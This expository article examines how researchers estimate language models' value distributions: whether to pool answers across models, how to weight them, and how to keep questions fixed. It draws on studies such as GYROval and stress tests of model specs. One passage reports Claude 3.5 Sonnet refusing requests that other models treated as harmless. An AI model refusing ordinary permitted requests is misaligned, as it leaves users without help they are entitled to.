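# Estimating the Values of Language Models: Model by Model or Pooled

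## Value distributions, separate estimates and pooled estimates

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token (a word or part of a word). People ask these programs what to do about jobs, marriages and ageing parents, and a usable answer has to put some considerations ahead of others. Researchers have therefore begun to measure which values the answers favour. They ask a model value-laden questions, or collect its replies to real users, and count how often each value is favoured. Some report a separate figure for each model, while others pool the answers of several models and report one figure for language models in general.

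Separate and pooled methods both estimate a *value distribution*, which is how often a model favours each of several values, or each answer to a value question, over repeated samples and a stated set of questions or scenarios, called *items*. If a model is given 100 items that set honesty against kindness and chooses the honest option in 90, its distribution over that set is 90% honesty and 10% kindness. A different set of items might well give 60% honesty.

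### What it means for a model to "express" a value

A claim that a model expresses a value is a claim about its text. In *Values in the Wild*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) count as a value any normative consideration (a view of what is good or ought to be done) that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. They judge this from the replies alone. If a user complains of a mismatched role at work and the reply suggests reshaping the role, the reply expresses "personal agency", even if it never uses that phrase. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) uses a looser definition. Its instructions to annotators define values as character traits or behaviours expressed in text, and give humour as an example. The same text can therefore count as expressing a value under one definition but not under another.

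One of the three main ways researchers observe expressed values is the *forced choice*, in which the model must pick one of two options. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), the model is given two observations about the world and must reply only "A" or "B" to indicate which implied state of the world it would prefer. For *GYROval* (2026), Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues write scenarios in which both options are legitimate, so there is no answer key, and score a model by the share of its answers that fall on one chosen side.

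With a *rating scale*, the model gives a degree instead. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include power, tradition and benevolence. For each value, the model rates whether advice to a user should encourage it (coded as +1), discourage it (−1) or stay neutral (0).

With *classified free text*, the model writes as it normally would, and a classifier, usually another language model, labels the values in the text. Huang and colleagues took 700,000 conversations, kept the 308,210 subjective ones and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label them, finding 3,307 distinct values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations. Unlike the shares in a forced choice, these percentages do not add up to 100, because each conversation had four labels on average. Some studies mix the methods. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics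 of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) makes the model choose A or B, with no compromise allowed, and then has OpenAI's GPT-4o score the written defence on each of Schwartz's ten values.

The method used to measure a model's values can change the results a good deal. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to reply "equal preference" or "depends", such replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of answers to questions about stated preferences. A forced choice would have recorded each of these replies as a preference for some value. Didenko and colleagues cite a starker case from STONIC, an earlier test of Schwartz values, in which the median rank correlation between the same model's questionnaire answers and free-text completions was only 0.04.

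A researcher can also estimate a model's opinion distribution without sampling its answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, asked nine models US opinion-poll questions and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer letter as its next token. These probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, are the model's opinion distribution on that question. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), when a model is asked to state percentages in words, those percentages match the shape of human opinion, while the next-token probabilities reflect what the model itself would answer. Estimating the model's own value distribution therefore requires the probabilities or repeated answers.

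Researchers disagree about whether a model *holds* values. Santurkar and colleagues write of "LM opinions" for brevity but do not view models as having opinions of their own. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, think that models do have values. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, report that answers fluctuate between runs but keep returning to the same region, and infer a latent, stable preference structure. This regularity is good evidence that there is something to estimate, but weaker evidence of an inner value system, since training that rewards one style of answer could produce the same pattern.

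The region can also move when the writing task changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same paired choices inside different writing tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post. The implied exchange rates between outcomes (how many lives in one geographic region equal one life in another) shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Researchers can estimate values without resolving the dispute, because both camps count the same answers, but both should report the conditions under which the model gave them.

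### Repeated samples, items and models

Suppose models chose honesty over kindness in half of all the choices in a dataset. A single model may answer the same item differently from run to run, because models ordinarily draw each token at random from weighted candidates. The items may also differ, so that the model always picks honesty about a medical diagnosis and always picks kindness about a bad haircut. Or the models may differ, with one always choosing honesty and another always choosing kindness. "Distribution" can refer to any of these kinds of variation, and many reports don't specify which.

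Zhang and colleagues use 150,000 queries per model across 625 scenarios, an average of 240 per scenario, and represent each model as a cloud of all its responses. A wide cloud could come from a model that wavers within a scenario, or from one that answers each scenario consistently but differs between scenarios.

An equation from psychometrics, the statistics of psychological testing, pulls the sources apart. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate over 100,000 words on scales such as arousal, morality and gender association, with five repeats per word. They modelled the rating of item i by model j on repeat k as

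y_ijk = μ + τ_i + β_j + ι_ij + ε_ijk

Here μ is the overall mean, and τ_i is the amount by which item i shifts the ratings of all models together. β_j is a response bias, model j's tendency to rate high or low regardless of the item. ι_ij is model j's particular reaction to item i, and ε_ijk is the variation between repeats. The difference between models therefore has two parts, β and ι, and only ι depends on the content of the items.

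On average, τ accounted for 32.1% of the variance in the ratings and ι for 16.9%, though ι's share ranged from 4.8% for valence (how positive a word is) to 34.0% for gender association. These percentages come from word ratings, so they can't be assumed to hold for value choices, but the equation applies to any set of items that every model answers several times.

How the variance divides depends heavily on the quality being measured. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts for several qualities. Agreement among the models about how the texts differed accounted for 74% of the variance for sentiment, but only 34.4% on average across all the qualities. The paper concludes that averaging several models' scores does not automatically give a more reliable score.

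Confusing the sources can lead researchers to rely too heavily on repeats, which are easy to run. On tests of computer code, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repeated scores on the same item correlate at 0.59 to 0.95, which limits how much repetition can add. By the usual survey formula, at a correlation of 0.59, twenty repeats of one item carry about as much information as 1.6 independent answers. Value items may correlate less or more than code tests, but the same problem applies, so Didenko and colleagues use the scenario rather than the single answer as their unit of analysis.

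### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

An analyst who is estimating the values of several language models has to decide how much one model's answers should affect the estimate for another. A case study from Stan, a programming language for statistical models, describes three possible assumptions.

*No pooling* assumes that the models are unrelated. Each gets a *separate estimate*, which uses only that model's answers. The weakness of separate estimates is noise. If a model is equally likely to choose either of two options, the share of 20 independent answers that favor one option has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so neither 40% nor 60% would be unusual.

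*Complete pooling* assumes that the models are the same. The analyst merges all the answers as if they came from a single source and computes one *pooled estimate*.

*Partial pooling* uses the data to estimate how similar the models are. Each model keeps its own estimate, but the method pulls uncertain estimates towards the group average, most strongly when a model has few answers.

Ernst (2018), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Modelling for Tailoring Metric Thresholds*, compared complete, partial and no pooling by predicting how strongly the files in 115 software projects depend on other code. The typical error was 1.099 with complete pooling, 0.630 with no pooling and 0.523 with partial pooling. Most of the improvement came from letting projects differ. The further gain from partial pooling is harder to interpret, because in Ernst's equations the partially pooled model, unlike the unpooled one,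 also lets the effect of a file's role vary by project. But Ernst reports that the unpooled errors were much higher in projects with few files, where one would expect borrowing information from other projects to help.

Merging also distorts the reported uncertainty. Nicenboim and Vasishth (2016), in *Statistical methods for linguistic research*, warn that averaging over a group removes the variability within it and makes standard errors artificially small. They are writing about people and sentences, but the same arithmetic applies to models.

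### The pooled distribution as a mixture

Let p_m(v) be the share of model m's answers that favour value v. The pooled distribution is a weighted mixture of these shares:

p_pool(v) = Σ_m w_m p_m(v)

The sum runs over the models, and the weights w_m add up to one. They may be equal or proportional to each model's share of use, depending on whose values the estimate is meant to describe.

Santurkar and colleagues use the same formula for people, with survey weights that correct for who answered the poll. When a poll finds that 52% approve of a president, readers understand that 52% is the share of people who approve, not how much each person approves. With language models, it is much easier to mistake a share across models for the tendency of each one, because a single model can favour honesty 52% of the time when asked repeatedly.

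A pooled estimate can also show almost nothing about a model with a small weight. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for 91.0% of the conversations that Huang and colleagues sampled. If the remaining models went from never expressing a value to always expressing it, the pooled share would rise by nine percentage points. However, Huang and colleagues checked their mixed sample against conversations with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found very similar results.

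Suppose model A picks honesty over kindness in 90% of cases, model B does so in 10%, and the two have equal weight. The pooled share is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which matches neither model's behavior. Reading this 50% as a description of A or B is *conflation*, which means treating a pooled estimate as a description of each model when the models differ.

Variance shows what the merging has hidden. Code each answer as 1 for honesty and 0 for kindness. Answers with an honesty share of p then have variance p(1 − p), which for the merged answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This total splits exactly into a part within models and a part between them:

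p_pool(1 − p_pool) = Σ_m w_m p_m(1 − p_m) + Σ_m w_m (p_m − p_pool)²

The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within model A and the same within model B, so the average variance within models is 0.09. Each model's share is 0.4 away from the pooled share, so the variance between models is 0.4² = 0.16. In a second pair, by comparison, models C and D each pick honesty half the time.

| Pair | Honesty shares | Pooled share | Variance within models | Variance between models | Total variance |
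|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 90% and 10% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| C and D | 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The pooled share is the same for both pairs, and so is the total variance. It has to be, because for a choice between two values the pooled share alone fixes the total. An analyst with only the merged answers therefore cannot tell two opposed models from two undecided ones, and collecting more answers will not help. Ten thousand merged answers, treated as independent draws, give a standard error of half a percentage point around 50%, a very precise description of a model that does not exist. What the analyst needs is a record of which model gave which answer. (Even with that record, the 0.09 within models A and B still mixes items with repeats. Model A might favour honesty nine times in ten on every item, or always on nine items out of ten.)

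Models lean in opposite directions in practice. Kerche and colleagues audited GPT-4o-mini, found that it ranked places in the richer Global North higher, and treated this as an intrinsic feature of generative AI. Trhlik and colleagues repeated part of the audit on five other models, with 15 countries and questions such as which country has "better vibes". On the subjective questions, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models all leaned towards the Global South. Pooling their answers with those of GPT-4o-mini would at least partly cancel the opposite leans, and the result could be mistaken for neutrality.

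Separate estimates preserve the differences between models that disagree, but they can be noisy when there are few answers and hard to compare when the models were given different items. A pooled estimate is compact and precise, but it can hide those differences.

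## Deciding whose values are to be estimated

Whether to pool depends on what the estimate is for. Someone who asks what language models value may want to know about one model, the models people use, what all models share, or a model that nobody has tested yet, and each of these requires a different estimate.

### Four questions and their estimates

A hospital that is about to use a model to draft letters to patients needs a separate estimate of that model's values. It could not learn from an average over the whole market whether its own model is typical.

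A regulator may care more about *what users encounter on average*. Estimating this requires pooling the models and weighting each by its use. If people bring one model mostly computer code and another mostly marital problems, the analyst also has to sample requests from each model's own traffic rather than give both models the same items. Even then, the average may not describe any particular user, since someone who uses only one app encounters only that model's distribution.

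An analyst who wants to know what current models have in common needs both a pooled estimate and the spread between models, because models with opposed values can have the same average as models with similar ones.

The hardest question is what an untested model, such as next year's release, will do. That model has given no answers, so any estimate must come from other models. Partial pooling suits this case because it estimates both the average and how far models vary around it. The variance of the prediction is roughly the variance between models plus the squared standard error of the average. If the shares of 16 tested models have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average has a standard error of 5 points, and the prediction for a new model has a standard deviation of √(400 + 25) = 20.6 points. Testing more models reduces the standard error but not the variation between models.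 The calculation assumes that the new model resembles a random draw from the old group, which a new training method could make false.

### What counts as one model

A brand name such as "Claude" or "ChatGPT" may refer to several different networks at one time, and developers replace them without changing the name. Researchers therefore try to specify a *dated snapshot*, a fixed version with its own identifier. For example, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) lists "Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20241022" rather than just "Claude".

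The date of the test belongs in the record along with the snapshot, because the same snapshot can answer differently at different times. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) replicates an experiment on the trolley problem, in which one must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the utilitarian "Yes" in 30% of its answers, but in only 14% nine days later, with the same model and prompt. The original experiment had found 41.5% with the same snapshot, and the replication's author suspects that OpenAI changed its servers in between.

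The same network can also answer differently under different instructions. A *system prompt* is text that a developer or business places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the writing task around a choice was enough to shift a model's preferences, so an analyst should not assume that a system prompt leaves them unchanged. Many models also have a reasoning setting, which controls whether they work through a problem in text before answering. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, record whether each of 20 models always reasons, never does or decides for itself. Buyl and colleagues go further and treat every pairing of a model with a prompt language as a separate respondent.

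A harder problem is that a refusal may come from a safety filter rather than the model itself. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 4 Opus refused unusually many requests about biology, and attributes this to a separate classifier that Anthropic runs alongside the model. Researchers should count those refusals when estimating what users encounter, but exclude them, or at least report them separately, when estimating what the network itself favours.

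A workable definition is that one model is one snapshot under a stated system prompt, reasoning setting and language, with the filters noted. (The opposite mistake is also possible. Two product names that give identical answers may share one network, and an average that gives each name equal weight would count it twice.)

By this definition, merging several versions under one brand name is already pooling, and it can lose a lot of information. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues collected 9,245 distinct scenarios on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, two models of the same generation, disagreed strongly. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, they collected 21,953. A single figure for "Claude" or "OpenAI" averages over these disagreements.

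### Choosing the weights

After the analyst has decided what counts as a model, a pooled estimate still needs weights. In an invented example, 80% of answers from Claude models favour a particular value, compared with 40% from OpenAI models, 60% from Google's Gemini and 20% from xAI's Grok. The panel contains five Claude models, five OpenAI models, one Gemini and one Grok.

| Weighting | Claude | OpenAI | Gemini | Grok | Pooled share |
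|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per model | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 56.7% |
| Equal weight per developer | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 50% |
| Weight by use | 10% | 60% | 25% | 5% | 48% |

The last row, for instance, is 0.10 × 80 + 0.60 × 40 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.05 × 20 = 48.

All three figures are correct, but each is the answer to a different question. Many comparisons give every model equal weight by default, because that is the result of averaging the rows of a spreadsheet. This weighting is also the hardest to defend, because the result depends on how many versions of each brand the researcher happened to test. With one Claude model in the panel instead of five, the same calculation gives 45%, almost twelve points lower, even though no model's answers have changed.

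Giving each developer equal weight removes that problem and suits a question about the range of what companies build. But it counts Grok, with 5% of the use, as heavily as OpenAI's models, with 60%. Weighting by use is right for a question about what users encounter, but the weights go out of date as people switch products, and the analyst must decide whether "use" means users, conversations or words.

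The three results are fairly close together only because of these particular numbers, and the choice of weights can still matter. If OpenAI's models rose from 40% to 60%, the estimate weighted by use would rise by 12 points, but the estimate by developer would rise by only 5. No weighting removes the spread between the twelve models, whose shares have a standard deviation of about 21 points.

### Twelve models under forced trade-offs

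That invented panel has the same makeup as the one Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tested: five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. They wanted to find gaps in *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave, and they expected models to disagree most where those rules conflict or don't cover a case.

They began with 150,000 random pairs of values from the list that Huang, Durmus and colleagues had drawn from conversations with Claude. Three models then wrote requests in which a reply cannot fully serve both values. In one request, the user asks whether an internet provider should charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. The researchers also generated variants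 in which the user already favours one of the two values. They produced over 410,000 scenarios and report disagreement for a varied subset of more than 300,000.

To score the replies, Claude 4 Opus first wrote a rubric for each scenario, describing answers that range from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). An automated step then matched each of the twelve replies to a point on this scale, once for each value. Disagreement on scenario x is the larger of the two standard deviations across models:

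D(x) = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

A scenario counts as high disagreement when D is at least 1.5. If six models score 5 and six score 2, D is exactly 1.5. But eleven models at 6 and one at 0 give a D of about 1.66, so a high D does not always mean that the models have split into groups.

At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and the researchers found substantial divergence in more than 70,000. The second figure, about 23% of the scenarios, is better evidence of real disagreement, because a scenario counts toward the first if just one of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve models differs. In principle, the average pair could differ in only about 1% of scenarios.

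To compare values, the researchers removed near-duplicates and kept 43,960 high-disagreement scenarios. Claude 4 Opus read the replies to each scenario and named the values that distinguished each model's reply from the others. The researchers sorted these values into 26 categories and counted how often each model expressed values in each category.

Many categories separated the developers. Claude models more often showed "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity". OpenAI models leaned towards "efficiency and resource optimization" and "professional and technical excellence", and Gemini and Grok towards "emotional depth" and "critical thinking". (The paper's introduction instead groups Grok with OpenAI's models, on efficiency. Both could be true, but with one model each from Google and xAI, nobody can tell a developer's pattern from the habits of a single model.)

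Other categories, including "business effectiveness", "personal growth and wellbeing" and "social equity and justice", did not separate developers, but models still differed on them. For some values in these categories, one model showed the value 4.5 times as often as another. Averaging by developer would therefore keep much of the variation in ethical responsibility but lose much of it in business effectiveness.

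Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often differed by at least four points from nine or more of the other models. Grok 4 did so partly because it wrote things that others refused to write, such as a dark comedy routine about suicide, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it refused requests that others treated as harmless.

These results carry over to ordinary requests only to a limited extent. The scenarios force a trade-off by design, and many contain a user with strong preconceptions. The comparison of values also uses only the scenarios on which the models disagreed most, so it shows how the models differ but not how often.

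The selected scenarios are unusual, as the paper's compliance rates show. All five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification 76.1% of the time in a random sample from the full pool, but 39.3% of the time in the high-disagreement set. The counting method skews the estimate further because it includes only distinctive values, which excludes any value that all twelve models express equally. An estimate for ordinary use would need a sample of real requests, chosen without regard to disagreement, and a count of every value expressed.

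Zhang, Sleight and colleagues acknowledge two more limits in a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Their starting list favours values that Claude expresses, and most of the judges were Claude models. Neither limit would obviously create the differences between developers, but both could affect which differences the study could detect.

### Do models converge as they grow?

If models are becoming more alike, pooling should become safer with each generation. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report such a trend. They gave 23 models forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. From each model's choices they estimated a *utility* for every outcome, a number that is higher the more the model tends to prefer that outcome. Each model thus becomes a list of 500 numbers,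 and the researchers compared two lists u and v by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This measure is 1 when the two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Mazeika and colleagues then ordered the models by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Higher-scoring models had more similar utilities, even across model families. As scores rose, utilities also varied less among models with similar scores. They hypothesize that the cause is overlapping pre-training data (the text from which a model first learns).

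There is a duller explanation, which is that small models answer erratically. Random error pulls the correlation between two lists towards zero, roughly according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two lists, meaning how well each would correlate with a second, independent estimate for the same model. Two models with identical preferences and reliabilities of 0.5 would show a correlation of only 0.5. Raise both reliabilities to 0.95 and the correlation becomes 0.95, although neither model's preferences have moved. The results in *Utility Engineering* leave plenty of room for this. Larger models were more decisive, and they were much less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. For the largest models the chance of such a cycle fell below 1%. At least some of the rise in similarity is what one would expect from steadier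 answers alone. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) runs into the same ambiguity. Larger models varied less in their moral judgments, which could reflect a shared moral profile or just greater consistency within each model.

Wang and colleagues ran a partial retest with 20 newer models from ten providers. The models had to carry out, or at least begin, the task they chose, so that each choice had a consequence. More capable models again had more coherent preferences. Agreement between models depended on what they were choosing. The median rank correlation between two models was about 0.79 for kinds of questions, such as explaining a concept or giving relationship advice. It was around 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks from different industries, with a few pairs near zero or slightly negative.

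On the industry tasks, strong models tended to resemble other strong models, and weak models other weak ones. Noise cannot easily explain this, since models that answered at random would not resemble each other. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two groups differ in training or that some preferences appear only in more capable models. If so, an average over all 20 would mix two groups, and old models would be a poor guide to new ones. However, these are preferences about tasks, and a model's preference for explaining a concept over selling a house is weak evidence about its honesty or kindness.

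Other evidence on the trend is mixed. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared which sentences of a web page models chose to highlight. Agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026, which is a clear rise, but the task is only loosely related to values. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, tested models using the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of moral foundations and found that the differences between them increased with capability. Models can evidently converge on a broad list of outcomes without converging on morality.

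### Near-perfect agreement on everyday advice

Some of the strongest evidence that models have similar values comes from Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026). In *Knowing But Not Doing*, they turned 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions representing different values from Schwartz's ten. They then compared how often five American and five Chinese models chose each value. These frequencies correlated at 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair of models.

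Unlike the stress-test scenarios, these were not selected for disagreement, and everyday advice is much of what people want from a model, so the result deserves weight. Oddly, the average of the 47 human participants also correlated with the models at 0.99. One possible reason is that the options differ in quality as advice. In the paper's example, a parent is upset that her son's father is introducing the boy to a new partner without consulting her. One option is to insist on her position as a parent, and another is to propose a meeting to revisit their agreement. Most sensible respondents would pick the meeting, whatever their values. The shared item effect in Kriegmair and Wulff's equation would then be large and would obscure the differences between models.

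Individual people did vary, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. But each person answered only about 107 scenarios. By the researchers' calculation, that is enough to estimate, to within 15 points, how often a person chooses a value. Most of the models answered 75,000 queries, so part of the variation among people is noise. The models were less uniform on a standard values questionnaire, where the options are not rival pieces of advice. Gemini's average correlation with the others was 0.70, and every pair without Gemini correlated above 0.85.

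A correlation also does not reflect how large the scores are. If model A favours three values in 80%, 60% and 40% of cases and model B favours them in 50%, 40% and 30%, the correlation is 1, even though A favours the first value far more often. The data of Zhang, Chen and colleagues show something similar. Most of the leading models they tested were closest to the same human value profile, but on their distance measure, closed models averaged 86.7% above the human baseline and open ones 42.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 185.8%.

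### Disagreement about political figures

Buyl and colleagues, whose study later appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* (January 2026), looked for differences where one might most expect them. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supports. The request was simply "Tell me about" the person. In a new conversation, the same model then read the description and rated on a five-point scale how favourable it was to the person. The researchers labelled each person with one or more of 61 political tags and averaged the ratings for each tag.

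One dimension, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variance between respondents. A model's position depended on the language of the prompt and on the region where its developer is based. Models from the same country also differed. Among American models prompted in English, Google's was more favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to xAI's, and Meta's was closer to Google's. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's looked more international and Baidu's more domestic.

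The design has the advantage of not asking a model for its opinions outright. But because each model grades its own description, a difference in grading habits can look like a difference in politics. Region is also hard to separate from model size. The two models from Arabic-speaking countries have 9 and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while Meta's largest has 405 billion. And the study did not investigate causes, so its title is stronger than its evidence supports. The differences are harder to dismiss, especially those between large models from the same country.

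Which models resemble each other also depends on the questions asked. Google's and xAI's models were at opposite ends of the range of American models in this study, but Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found them side by side on emotional depth. The studies tested different versions, so the discrepancy may partly reflect change over time. Even so, an analyst who groups models by similarity on one topic should not assume the grouping will hold on another.

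### When pooling is defensible

The best case for pooling comes from everyday advice. Models learn from overlapping text, their developers all want a helpful assistant, and ten models ranked Schwartz's values in almost the same order when helping real people. If that result holds, a pooled ranking describes each of the ten nearly as well as its own ranking would, and it rests on ten times as many answers. For a new model with no answers yet, the average of earlier models is far better than no estimate.

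The best argument against pooling is that models differ most on the questions for which people consult such estimates. People already know that models recommend talking things over. They want to know what a model does when honesty would hurt, or when a user is wrong and does not want to hear it. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with nearly identical reasoning scores reacted in opposite ways to a user's false premise, and concluded that such behaviour reflects a developer's design choices. Those choices can differ between developers and change with the next release.

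The case against pooling is stronger for any claim about a particular model, or about how often models favour a value on a contested topic. Pooling is reasonable for a rough ranking of broad values in ordinary advice, and necessary for estimating the average across users. Pooling by mistake is harder to undo than separating models needlessly. An analyst can merge separate counts in a minute, but one who merged them and discarded the labels would have to rerun the whole test, perhaps on models that the developers have since withdrawn.

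## Asking every model the same questions

To pool or compare the answers of several models, a researcher needs to ask them all the same questions. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models the same set of scenarios and found that the models chose the more secular or emancipative option in 75.6% of answers about family but only 54.9% of answers about science. If a researcher tested one model only on the family scenarios and an identical model only on the science scenarios, the two would seem to differ by about 21 percentage points, and the researcher could easily mistake the effect of the topic for a difference in values.

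The remedy is a *fixed question panel*, a set of items that every model receives in the same wording and under the same conditions. (Natural conversations are an alternative, but users bring different requests to different models.) A fixed panel also makes comparisons more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that when models A and B answer the same n questions, the difference between their average scores has the variance

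(Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)) / n

where s_A and s_B are the two models' scores on a question. Some scenarios draw the same answer from almost every model, and the covariance term removes this shared part. If the two models' scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5, the variance is half of what two separate sets of questions would give. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

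### Conditions to hold constant or to balance

Conditions other than the text of the question can also change a model's answer. An analyst can hold a condition constant, which keeps the comparison fair but limits it to one version of that condition. Or the analyst can give every model each version equally often, which requires more queries but shows whether the comparison depends on the version.

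The evidence is mixed on how much a question's wording affects results. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) asked a set of now-old models 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. The large models answered paraphrases of a question at least as consistently as human participants did, though they were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia. But even if each model answers consistently, the ranking of several models may still change with the wording. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Mizrahi and colleagues in which 15 of 25 benchmark tasks had at least one pair of paraphrased prompts that produced negatively correlated model rankings.

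Option order matters because many models tend to choose one slot or one letter regardless of the option's content. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time. This bias differs between models, so a fixed order adds a different error to each model's score. Showing every item in both orders balances this out, and it requires no more queries if the researcher halves the number of repeats.

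The effect of the language a model is tested in can be mistaken for the model's values. Didenko and colleagues list one study that interviewed four models, each in its developer's language, so its results can't separate a Chinese model's values from the effect of asking in Chinese. When they gave eleven models a Russian translation of their own items, ten gave more emancipative answers. The average change was about three percentage points, but a small shift in one direction is enough to create a false difference between models tested in different languages.

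The task or role in the prompt can have a larger effect than paraphrasing, and leaving it out does not give a neutral result. In Trhlik and colleagues' country comparisons, all five models leaned further towards the Global North on subjective questions than they did on average when the prompt set no writing task. They leaned further towards the Global South than average when they were writing a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, one of the five, the choice of context significantly changed 37% of the comparisons tested, while paraphrasing the prompt changed 10%.

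*Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0 the model almost always picks the most likely one, and researchers often use this setting to get repeatable answers. Miller advises against it, and the case against it is especially strong when measuring a value distribution, because a model that would choose honesty in 60% of its answers to an item will choose it nearly every time at temperature 0. In one of Miller's examples, a model's probability of giving a particular answer is spread evenly between one third and one across the items. On average, the model gives that answer 67% of the time at the normal temperature and 75% of the time at temperature 0. The distortion may be small in practice, since Didenko and colleagues retested eleven models at the temperatures their developers recommend and found no significant change in any of them.

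Refusals can cause models that were asked the same questions to be scored on different ones. If a model refuses the ten most sensitive items and the analyst drops them, that model's score leaves out questions that count toward the other models' scores. The analyst can check for this by rescoring all the models on the items that every one of them answered. In the study by Didenko and colleagues, refusals and unreadable replies made up only 1.79% of the English answers, but they were concentrated, with three models from the Russian company Yandex each giving no usable answer to 11 items. Filling the gaps with each item's most common answer barely changed the results.

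### The crossed design of GYROval

GYROval, the panel that Didenko and colleagues built, balances topic and role. Its items measure two axes that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. One axis runs from sacred to secular values and the other from obedient to emancipative ones. Each item's two options represent opposite ends of an axis.

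The researchers crossed three features of a scenario:

- seven themes: arts, education, family, lifestyle, science, wellness and work
- four roles: the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf, or judges another person's behaviour
- eight facets, four per axis: agnosticism, relativism, scepticism and defiance for secular values, and autonomy, choice, equality and voice for emancipative ones

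Every combination has one item, which makes 7 × 4 × 8 = 224 items. (The published file has 225 rows because one item appears twice.) Every theme has the same mix of roles and facets, so a difference between family and science cannot be due to one theme having more items about judging other people. The design does not remove the effect of individual scenarios, since the family and science items still describe different situations.

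Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios. Three experts approved a first batch of 91, which served as examples for the rest. The twenty models tested included Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek v3.2 and several Russian models. Seventeen models answered each item 30 times and the other three answered it 50 times, all at temperature 0. A model's score is the share of its answers on the side called the *counted pole*, which is the secular or the emancipative end.

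### Kendall's W and its chance level

Each of the four roles produces its own ranking of the twenty models. *Kendall's W* measures how well several rankings agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Add up each model's ranks across the m rankings to get its rank sum R_i, and let R̄ be the average of these sums. With n models,

W = 12 Σ_i (R_i − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when all the rankings are the same, because one model is then first in every ranking and another is last in every ranking, which spreads the rank sums as widely as possible. The more the rankings conflict, the more high and low ranks cancel, which brings the sums closer together and lowers W. Suppose three models rank 1, 2, 3 under one role and 1, 3, 2 under another. Their rank sums are 2, 5 and 5, the average is 4, and the squared distances from that average add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. W is then 12 × 6 / (4 × 24) = 0.75.

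That sounds like strong agreement, but two random rankings would score 0.5 on average. The reason is that W depends on ρ̄, the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings:

W = (1 + (m − 1)ρ̄) / m

Random rankings have an average correlation of zero, so W = 1/m. The chance level is therefore 0.5 for two rankings, 0.25 for four and 0.14 for seven. With two rankings, a W of 0 means that one is the exact reverse of the other. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), which uses W to compare ways of scoring factual accuracy, mistakenly equates a W of 0 with essentially random rankings.

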